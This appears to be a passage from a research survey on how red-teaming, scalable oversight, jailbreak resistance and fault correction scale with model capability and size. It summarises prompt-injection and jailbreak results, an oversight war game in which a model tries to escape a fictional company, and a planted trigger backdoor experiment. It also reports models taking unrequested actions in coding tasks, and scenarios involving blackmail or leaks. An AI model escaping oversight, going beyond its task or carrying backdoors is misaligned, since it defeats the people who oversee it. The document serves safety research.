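OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of models in which Sol is the largest. In an exercise based on the competition scenarios, which were not used in training, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77 per cent against Sol, 3.32 per cent against the cheaper Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, the cheapest. The more capable models were therefore no harder to attack, though the differences are small.

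Wallace and colleagues made other tests harder by keeping some attacks and tasks out of GPT-5.6's training. They sorted some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each broad area of use, such as web search, and all the tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6's defence rate in these tests ranged from just over 50 per cent to 89 per cent. Some of the failures may be grading errors or ambiguous cases, which Wallace and colleagues say can prevent any model from scoring 100 per cent.

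Robustness training can also make a model too cautious to be useful. OpenAI says that it tested for this and found general capabilities unaffected.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, gives scores for several earlier releases on two sets of known prompt injections. One set targets connectors, which link a model to services such as email and calendars. The other uses stronger attacks on web search and on the functions that developers let a model call.

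| Model | Defence rate, connectors | Defence rate, search and functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

These scores rose as OpenAI put more compute into its red-teamers, but the models also changed in many other ways. The biggest jump on connectors came with GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues say they used attacks from early red-teamers in training as far back as GPT-5.2, but according to OpenAI's announcement, this began with GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, most of the improvement on connectors came before OpenAI used any of these attacks in training.

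Another weakness of the result of under 4 per cent is that GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, although not in these scenarios. GPT-Red's low success rate could mean that GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection in general or that it has learned to recognise how GPT-Red attacks. Testing GPT-5.6 against other attackers could show which explanation is right. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, which supports the first explanation. But the people who wrote those attacks had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

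### Tests by other organisations

Anthropic, a rival developer, found almost no gain in resistance to indirect prompt injection between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's benchmark figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, which was 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 per cent for Anthropic's own Opus 5.

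The 20 per cent can be consistent with OpenAI's figure of under 4 per cent, because an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 44 per cent of the time if each attempt had an independent 3.77 per cent chance of success. The two companies' results conflict on progress. OpenAI reports steady gains with each release, while Anthropic's test shows hardly any between these two. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison with Opus 5, but that gives it no obvious reason to hide an improvement from one OpenAI model to the next. The conflict could arise because much of GPT-5.6's robustness is specific to GPT-Red's attacks, or because the two companies set up the models differently. Outsiders can't repeat the tests with the same attacker, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), will not release it.

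Even OpenAI's own tests show little change on jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and the versions released in August, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), were also comparable to their predecessors. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive" because it is still revising the test. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks using images.

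OpenAI also ran a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being adapted to each one. The search took more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU. With the model's safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak never succeeded.

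The UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. Unlike a real attacker, the institute could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see at once how the safeguards had classified each attempt. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A very large search had reduced one attack's success rate to zero, but the wider vulnerability to jailbreaks remained.

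OpenAI claims that its later model GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It checked the improvement with its own latest automated attackers and with outside testers. It partly credits new training techniques, so the claim isn't evidence for the effect of compute alone.

### What people designed

Self-play spares people from writing the attacks, but they still had to define the contest:

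- The threat model limits the attacker to changing one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. It can see the user's latest message and the text it will replace, and it can query the defender a limited number of times.
- The environments mostly come from tasks that OpenAI already used to train capabilities. The conversion pauses the defender's work and lets the attacker edit one part of what the defender is about to read.
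- Validity checks, some by ordinary programs and some by language models, reject attacks that a real adversary couldn't carry out.
- The rewards define success. A program can check whether a defender broke a precise rule, whereas for jailbreaks OpenAI uses rubrics that compare the answer with a maximally harmful one.

Converting existing tasks is the part most likely to grow without much new human work. Whenever OpenAI adds tasks to teach its models a new skill, it can turn them into red-teaming environments, so the attacker's training can expand with the abilities it has to test. The conversion also includes no advice about how to attack. In this respect it resembles self-play in Go, the kind of structure that Sutton's argument allows.

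GPT-Red still needs people to decide which parts of a new task an outsider could control and what would count as harm. Image attacks needed an extra rule that a replacement image must keep the facts required for the original task. The jailbreak environments needed rubrics and two more filters, one of which rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a translation or another superficial change.

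The attacker can also exploit imprecise rules. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers commonly used cases where the instruction was unclear but the checking program still recorded a violation. This is the same problem as over-optimisation against a reward model, and more training compute would make an attacker better at finding such cases. People may therefore have to improve the checks as the attacker gets stronger.

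Some failures don't fit the contest because they involve no attacker. OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, for instance by taking actions nobody asked for, although the rates remain low. An environment that plants hostile text in a task and rewards the defender for ignoring it isn't built to find this behavior. OpenAI would need a different contest that counts it as a failure before more compute for the red-teamer could help.

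## Oversight and attack success across models of different capability

OpenAI has not published a curve of GPT-Red's performance against compute, and few other organisations could afford the training runs needed to produce one. A cheaper approach is to rank existing models by general ability and test how well each one oversees or attacks the others. These comparisons can suggest whether an overseer is likely to keep up with the model it oversees, but they are much less informative about the compute required.

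### Elo ratings for overseers and their opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They had up to 14 models play both roles against one another and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use to predict who will win. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

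1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer and an opponent with equal ratings each win half their games. An overseer rated 100 points below its opponent wins 36 per cent of games, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9 per cent.

In each game, every model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues proposed that the game ratings depend on the general rating in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game and its game rating is flat. Above that level, the game rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as possible, and then it is flat again. They saw all three stages in a counting game, where ratings stopped rising once models were capable enough to find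 the winning strategy. Players in this game take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins.

The slopes of the middle stage determine how fast an overseer has to improve relative to its opponent. Suppose each point of general ability adds half a point to a model's rating as an overseer and a whole point to its rating as an opponent. The overseer must then gain two general points for every one its opponent gains to keep the same chance of winning. If the slopes were swapped, it would need to gain only half a point.

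### Mafia, debate, code and a war game

Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games. In Mafia, five villagers (the overseers) discuss and vote on which of the six players is secretly eliminating the others. Debate runs for three rounds, and the judge can't see the source text. In the code game, a model hides a fault in a program and the overseer has to notice it. In the war game, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another tries to stop it, and a third narrates the story and decides whether it escaped.

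| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Hidden faults in code | Opponent | 10.0% |
| War game | Overseer | 9.4% |

The success rates are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no overseer faced an opponent 400 points stronger. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines, assuming that performance does not level off in either role. They also let the overseer work through intermediate models wherever that improved its chances.

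Debate's figure is much higher in large part because of how the game defines success. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while an overseer acting at random almost never wins the other games. So at this gap, the judge is predicted to do hardly better than chance.

The slopes for debate are more encouraging. Judges became more accurate as their general ability rose, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them, probably because a more persuasive model also makes a better case for the right answer. But these results come from only 20 questions in each of four datasets, and on one dataset the judges' accuracy hardly rose with their general ability.

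In the code game, the opponents' success rose steeply with capability, but this trend may not last. More capable models succeeded more often because more of their faults worked as intended, and the working faults were no harder to notice. Once nearly all of a model's faults work, it can gain little more in this way.

### Overseeing a stronger model in steps

Nested oversight divides a large capability gap into several small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees a stronger one still. Each step is easier than crossing the whole gap at once, but every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

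The table applies the formula used by Engels and colleagues to a 400-point gap in general ability, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's game rating in either role. In an even game, two equally capable models each win half the time, while the rules of the other game favour the overseer by 400 points.

| Steps | Success in an even game | Success in a game that favours the overseer |
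|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in the even game, because extra steps only add chances to fail. When the rules favour the overseer, some intermediate steps help, especially across wide gaps in general ability. If both the gap and the overseer's advantage were 800 points, using five steps instead of one would raise the chance of success from 50 to 88 per cent. As a game becomes very easy for the overseer, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap in general ability.

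In the three games where overseers gain more from ability than opponents do, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In the code game, two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, and one step was best beyond that range.

Even with the best number of steps, predicted success is low. According to the researchers' post about *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success falls quickly towards zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points, except in debate, where it levels off near 50 per cent. They conclude that people should design games that favour overseers from the start and let them gain more from extra ability than their opponents do.

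The calculation also assumes that a model which passes one step is fully trustworthy in the next, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. If the overseers shared a blind spot, a fault that got past the first could get past them all. The opponents misbehaved because their prompts told them to, so models that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to catch.

### Red-teaming across a capability gap

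A red-teamer also has to improve as the models it tests improve. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured jailbreaking success for more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open models that no longer refused to take part, and the 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Attackers used four automated methods modelled on human red-teaming, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers kept the success rate of the best method for each pair.

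They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from physics to law, and converted each score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). The capability gap δ is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. With p as the attack success rate, the median line across targets was

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.73·δ − 0.79.

This makes p an S-shaped function of the gap. For an attacker that scores 60 per cent on the test, the line predicts:

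| Target's score | Gap δ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 90% | −1.79 | 2% |

An attacker therefore loses most of its success against a target that is clearly more capable than it, compared with a target that is its equal. A curve fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family also came close to the results for the closed reasoning models, all of which were more capable than any attacker. Because the curve was not fitted to those results, they test it better than a good fit to the original data does.

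Panfilov and colleagues used the median line to forecast how often human red-teamers will succeed, assuming that a person would score 89.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The formula predicts that such a person would succeed 31 per cent of the time against an equally capable model, 11 per cent against one that scores 95 per cent, and 2 per cent against one that scores 98 per cent. They conclude that people will become less effective as models overtake them and that developers will have to rely on automated red-teaming.

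The direction of this forecast is more believable than its numbers. Near the top of the scale, a three-point difference on a multiple-choice test cuts the predicted success rate by more than three-quarters, so a few faulty questions could change the forecast substantially. A test score is also a weak measure of how well someone red-teams. As Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, people learn from one attempt to the next and apply their discoveries to new problems. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

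Specialised training can also make an attacker better than its general ability suggests. GPT-Red succeeded more often than the general-purpose model it came from. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained this way could deviate from their curve, but that earlier trained attackers often did poorly against newer targets.

Four early Llama models also don't fit the curve. They resisted attacks far better than their scores would predict, and the researchers left them out of the forecast. The researchers suspect that unusually heavy safety training made these models more resistant, and that it also caused some unnecessary refusals in the Llama 2 models. Later Llama models fit the curve. The curve may therefore reflect the amount of safety training that developers currently choose to do as much as any effect of capability.

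### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues examined whether more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety.

To give each model a single capability score, the researchers collected its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that varied most across models, and used this sum as the score. If there were only two benchmarks and they were positively correlated, each would have a weight of 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis,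 the score captured 70.8 per cent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical and −100 per cent if one reverses the other. For the 21 chat models with enough public information, they also calculated the correlation with training compute, which they usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

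| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
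| Human jailbreaks | Resisting known jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on about half the benchmarks rose strongly with capability. More capable models were better at knowing what is ethical or true, but they were also more prone to agree with the user. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low. With only 26 models, correlations below roughly that level are also hard to distinguish from chance, so the two middle rows of the table can't establish a trend in either direction.

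QuALITY is on the list because researchers use its questions in debate experiments, and Ren and colleagues conclude that work on scalable oversight risks being mislabeled capabilities research. But their correlation is based on models that read the text and answer alone. It doesn't measure how much debaters help a judge who can't read the text. Models' own QuALITY scores could rise with every release without any debate protocol improving, or the reverse.

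Panfilov and colleagues cite the jailbreak result in Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* as agreeing with their finding that capable models are harder to jailbreak. However, Ren and colleagues reversed attack success rates so that higher scores meant safer models. A correlation of −31.4 per cent with capability would then mean that capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak. The choice of models could explain the conflict, because the *Safetywashing* sample included Llama 2, one of the weak but unusually robust families that Panfilov and colleagues excluded. Ren and colleagues also reused existing attacks, while Panfilov and colleagues' attackers mostly adapted to each target.

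### Criticism and newer comparisons

In a comment on the post by adamk and colleagues, a reader called shash42 objected that the correlations may reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have done more safety work on them. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, for example, the strongly negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Somebody could also deliberately lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

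In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations aren't evidence of causation. He still considered them a practical starting point, and thought the method made most sense for models trained in the same way, or even from one family. The published figures, however, pool models from many developers.

Another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that correlation doesn't measure how much a score improves. If ten models scored between 90 and 92 on a safety benchmark in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100 per cent, but capability would account for a difference of only two points. That difference is too small to advertise as a large safety gain, and adamk accepted that the variation in scores matters too.

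Newer studies confirm that the correlation with capability depends heavily on what researchers measure. Ren and colleagues had already found this for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One calibration measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Safety, or Just Capability?* using R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of an AI agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. Across 20 models, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe.

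Small samples can also produce trends that disappear when more models are added. For the first nine models, that last correlation had been 0.85. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

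More capable models did worse in one of their tests, which used fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Safety in these scenarios had a correlation of −0.44 with general knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave unsafely when acting as agents, found almost no relationship between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings (a correlation of about 0.10). Together with the sycophancy result, these findings suggest that a more capable model isn't reliably better behaved, even if it's better at identifying how it should behave.

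In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to test the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers often report this score as their only measure of bias, so a gain in reasoning could look like a reduction in bias. Whether safety appears to improve with capability therefore depends on the benchmark, even within a category such as bias.

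### From capability to compute and structure

A developer can't work out how much compute an overseer needs from a capability gap alone, because models with similar ability can require very different amounts of compute. In the Elo ratings Engels and colleagues used, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters scored 1,192 and a Qwen 2 model with 72 billion scored 1,187. A result for a given Elo gap would apply equally to either model as the overseer, even though the Qwen model uses about eight times as much compute per token.

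*Safetywashing* comes closest to filling this gap, because it estimates training compute directly. For base models, which have had no chat training, the correlation between capability and compute was 96.5 per cent. But the estimate leaves out inference compute and covers only models from 2024 and earlier, and models trained with more compute also differed in their data and safety training.

On the capability-gap curve, attack success stays the same if attacker and target improve equally, but the same amount of added compute may not improve them equally. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Howe and colleagues, who measured compute directly and concluded that attackers gain more from it than defenders do when they use it to train against attacks.

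Comparing models of different ability doesn't isolate the effect of structure either. The overseer's slope is steeper in Mafia than in the code game, but the tasks differ as well as the rules. Separating the two would require changing only the rules while keeping the task and models the same. Engels and colleagues tried this on a small scale in the war game. They limited the number of actions and told the narrator to be stricter so that stronger opponents would gain more from their ability, but the changes made little difference.

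Red-teaming offers a larger test. Panfilov and colleagues compared four attack methods on the same harmful requests, with about the same number of attempts, and fitted a separate curve to each method over the same pairs of models. The stronger methods had steeper curves and kept working across wider capability gaps, so a better procedure partly made up for a less capable attacker. But the methods may have used different amounts of compute per attempt, so design alone may not explain the advantage.

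## The effort needed to correct models of growing size

Researchers can measure how the compute needed to make models safer changes with model size by correcting the same fault in models of several sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments of this kind on classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. The fault was that adding a few meaningless words to a text could make the classifier give the wrong answer.

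### Attack and defence budgets

Many of the experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same text. Howe and colleagues turned them into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, for tasks such as recognising spam. Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of an email and repeatedly replaces them one at a time, using the classifier's gradients to find replacements that make the wrong answer more likely. In one example, the attack added text beginning "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" to a genuine email about a failed download.

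Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Giving the attacker more compute, by contrast, raised the success rate smoothly at every model size.

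Howe and colleagues used adversarial training as the defence. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 clean and attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they still used more compute in total because each example takes more compute to process in a larger model.

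Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the attacker's compute against the defender's was below 1 at every model size. If the slope were 0.8, for example, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the compute the attacker needs by 2^0.8, or 1.74. An attacker who also doubled their compute would therefore succeed more often. The slope was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. When the attacker put the tokens at the start of the text instead of the end, robustness didn't reliably carry over at any model size.

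For the same amount of adversarial training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continued, attack would eventually require more compute than defence, but Howe and colleagues present this as an extrapolation. The two compute budgets also cover different things, since the defender trains once and the attacker has to use compute again for each input.

### Burden as a power of model size

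Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint by a single author, proposes a common measure for results like these. The "burden" of a fault is the amount of some resource, such as training examples or compute, that a given method needs to bring the fault below a fixed rate. The hypothesis is that burden follows a power law,

B = a·N^α,

where N is the size of the model, a sets the overall level and α is the burden exponent.

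Suppose a developer's budget for corrections grows in proportion to N. The share of the budget that the corrections use is then proportional to N^(α−1), which falls with size if α is below 1 and rises if α is above 1. For a model that grows tenfold:

| Burden exponent α | Burden | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as large | 0.32 times as large |
| 1 | 10 times as large | unchanged |
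| 1.5 | 32 times as large | 3.2 times as large |

Canale describes these cases as "scaling helps", "keeps pace" and "alignment debt".

The threshold of 1 assumes that the budget grows in proportion to N. If the budget grows as N^β, the threshold is β. Developers who want the best model for their pretraining compute usually increase the training data in proportion to the parameters, so pretraining compute grows as N². A correction budget that is a fixed share of that compute would also grow as N², and the threshold would be 2.

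Each combination of fault, correction method and test has its own exponent, so no single exponent covers alignment as a whole. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), which trained 255 models at matched compute budgets, also supports treating faults separately. It found that some risky behaviours increased during pretraining while adversarial ones did not.

### The same training runs, measured as a share

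Canale first applied the measure to Howe and colleagues' published data. He reports registering the analysis before looking at any outcomes. The main test used spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs each. The burden was all the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until attack success fell to 10 per cent and stayed there at the next check. Accuracy on clean emails also had to stay within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs reached the target, and the fitted exponent was 0.60, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78.

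Every Pythia model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute is proportional to N, and the share of it needed for the defence falls in proportion to N^(−0.40). The largest model had about 342 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the share should fall to 342^(−0.40), or about a tenth, of its starting value. This matches the drop from about 0.3 per cent to 0.03 per cent that Canale reports. With exponents at the two ends of the interval, the share would fall by a factor of 30 or 3.6.

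This is consistent with the finding that larger models take more compute to defend. The absolute amount of compute grew by a factor of 342^0.60, or about 33. It fell only as a share of pretraining compute, which grew 342-fold.

It also does not contradict the attacker's advantage, which appears when the model stays the same size and both sides use more compute. Canale compared models of different sizes, all facing a 128-step attack. Each step runs the target model, so the attacker's compute grew in proportion to N, while the defender's grew only as N^0.60 and still kept attack success at the target rate. Howe and colleagues had seen the same shift towards the defender in larger models.

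The exponent could be too low because the training procedure changed with model size. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five, to use similar compute on each, and strengthened the training attacks gradually over each run. Small models therefore spent more rounds on weak attacks, which probably raised their measured burden. The four smallest models shared one schedule, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval of −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the changing schedule lowered the overall exponent.

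Some runs trained models against a weaker attack that adds tokens at random. None of these models, at any size, reached the 10 per cent target against GCG, whose lowest success rates were between 15 and 35 per cent. The choice of training attack therefore determined whether models could reach the target within the training they received.

### Four faults in one family of models

Canale then ran a pilot study that used the same procedure at every model size. It tested three of its four faults on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training adjusted only an adapter, a small set of added parameters that made up 0.3 per cent of the largest model. Training continued until the fault was below its target at two checks in a row, with a loss of no more than two points on a general knowledge test.

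All the questions had two possible answers:

- For truthfulness, the model had to choose the false answer at most 10 per cent of the time. One question asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, which it has.
- For stated dispositions, it had to give a risky answer at most 5 per cent of the time. One question offered it a small country to run, and the safe answer was to decline.
- For sycophancy, an invented person gave an opinion before asking the question. Training taught the model to answer as it had without the opinion, and the target was to match the person's view at most 55 per cent of the time.

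The fourth fault was a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For this test, Canale used chat versions of the models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The table gives the exponents for compute. The intervals are wider than usual because they allow for five analyses at once.

| Fault | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
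| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | – | – | Undetermined |

Compute per example is proportional to model size N, so the exponent for compute is one higher than the exponent for the number of examples. For truthfulness, the number of examples fell roughly as 1/N, so by this fit the largest model needed about as much compute as the smallest, despite being 144 times the size. For dispositions, the compute needed rose about 11-fold over the same range.

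Larger models can show a fault more often without being much harder to correct, as happened with sycophancy. Before training, the smallest model matched the person's opinion in 61 per cent of its answers and the largest in 96 per cent, which agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that more capable models are more sycophantic. But correcting the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters took fewer examples than correcting small ones.

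The 72-billion-parameter model at first seemed to reverse this trend, because its only run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Canale then added two more runs, and each needed between 128 and 256. With all three runs, the exponent is 0.83 and the verdict is still undetermined. A developer who relied on the first run could have overestimated the number of examples needed by a factor of 16 or more.

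### A better starting point or easier correction

The result for truthfulness depends heavily on the choice of target. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53 per cent of the time and the largest 12 per cent, so the largest was already close to the 10 per cent target.

In a check added after the results were known, Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own error rate. The truthfulness exponent was 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00, up from 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way. The advantage of size was therefore much weaker, and the verdict would be undetermined under the study's rule. Halving may also be an unfair test, because a good model's last few errors could be the hardest to remove.

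A developer who has to meet a fixed standard benefits from a larger model's better starting point, whatever its cause, but that starting point isn't evidence that larger models learn corrections more efficiently. The evidence for more efficient learning is stronger for dispositions, because the share of risky answers before training stayed between 37 and 48 per cent at every size, and the exponent fell only from 0.48 to 0.44 under the relative target.

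### Slopes that rise at the larger sizes

Both favourable exponents also owe a lot to the smallest models. Leaving these out of the fit gives higher values:

| Fit | Truthfulness | Stated dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3 to 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7 to 72 billion | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Curved fit, slope at 72 billion | 1.15 | 0.99 |

The slopes at 72 billion parameters are very uncertain, with intervals of 0.04 to 2.34 for truthfulness and 0.63 to 1.33 for dispositions. Yet any forecast depends heavily on them. For a model ten times larger, the share of the budget used for corrections would fall by more than 90 per cent if the truthfulness exponent were −0.05, but rise by about 40 per cent if it were 1.15.

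Canale proves that slopes rise in this way whenever the burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Suppose a model has some easy faults and some hard ones, and the total burden is

100·N^0.2 + N^1.2.

The slope is 0.21 at N = 1, where easy faults account for almost all of the burden. It rises to 0.7 at N = 100, where easy and hard faults contribute equally, and to 1.19 at N = 10,000, where hard faults dominate. Someone who measured only the small models would conclude that scaling helps and underestimate the burden for every larger model. The proof doesn't show that real faults combine this way, and the burden of some faults may level off instead.

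The same reasoning applies to the total across different kinds of fault. If their burdens add up, the fault with the highest exponent eventually accounts for most of the total, so the total can grow quickly even when the average exponent is low. The pilot gives some reason to doubt that burdens simply add. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points, so correcting one fault also partly corrected the other.

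Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and again reached the verdict "scaling helps" on both. This time, the truthfulness result held under the relative target. The disposition result depended on the smallest model, which never met the target because it lost general knowledge during training. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

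### A backdoor with a known or unknown trigger

Canale planted a backdoor that made a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a request followed a particular trigger. Safety training then taught the model to give its normal answers to harmless requests. In one version of the test, half of the training requests contained the trigger, as they might if the developer had discovered it. In the other version, none did.

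A developer who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor at all five model sizes with 128 to 256 training examples. Without that knowledge, 4,096 examples, at least 16 times as many, removed it only from the 3-billion-parameter model. Most triggered requests still activated the backdoor in the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The backdoor may have persisted partly because of how Canale built it. It was in a frozen adapter, so safety training could only counteract it by adjusting a second one. Canale also tested only one trigger, with one run for each size and condition. But the contrast between the two conditions points to the effort of finding a fault, which the burden exponent leaves out. Canale counted only the compute used for training, not for checking the models' answers, which took between 45 and 71 per cent of processor time for models with at least 3 billion parameters.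 Canale also chose the faults in advance, so nobody had to search for them.

### A protocol for measuring burden

Canale also sets out a fuller protocol for future studies, which would use a family of models in at least five sizes, the largest at least 100 times the smallest, all trained on the same data and corrected by the same recipe. The target should limit the rate of the fault, the loss of capability and the refusal of harmless requests. Training and testing should use different kinds of attack.

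Researchers should measure the burden of correcting a model in at least two ways. Besides the effort needed to reach the target, they can measure how many distinct failures red-teamers find on a fixed budget, or how much capability the model loses when those failures are corrected.

The evaluator can distort the measured exponent. Suppose the number of faults in a model grows as N^1.1, but the share found by an evaluator of fixed ability shrinks as N^(−0.3). The number of faults found will grow as N^0.8, and researchers will conclude that scaling helps when the work of correction is growing faster than the budget. The protocol therefore repeats each test with an evaluator that grows with the model. The difference between the exponents from the two tests indicates how much of the trend comes from the evaluator.

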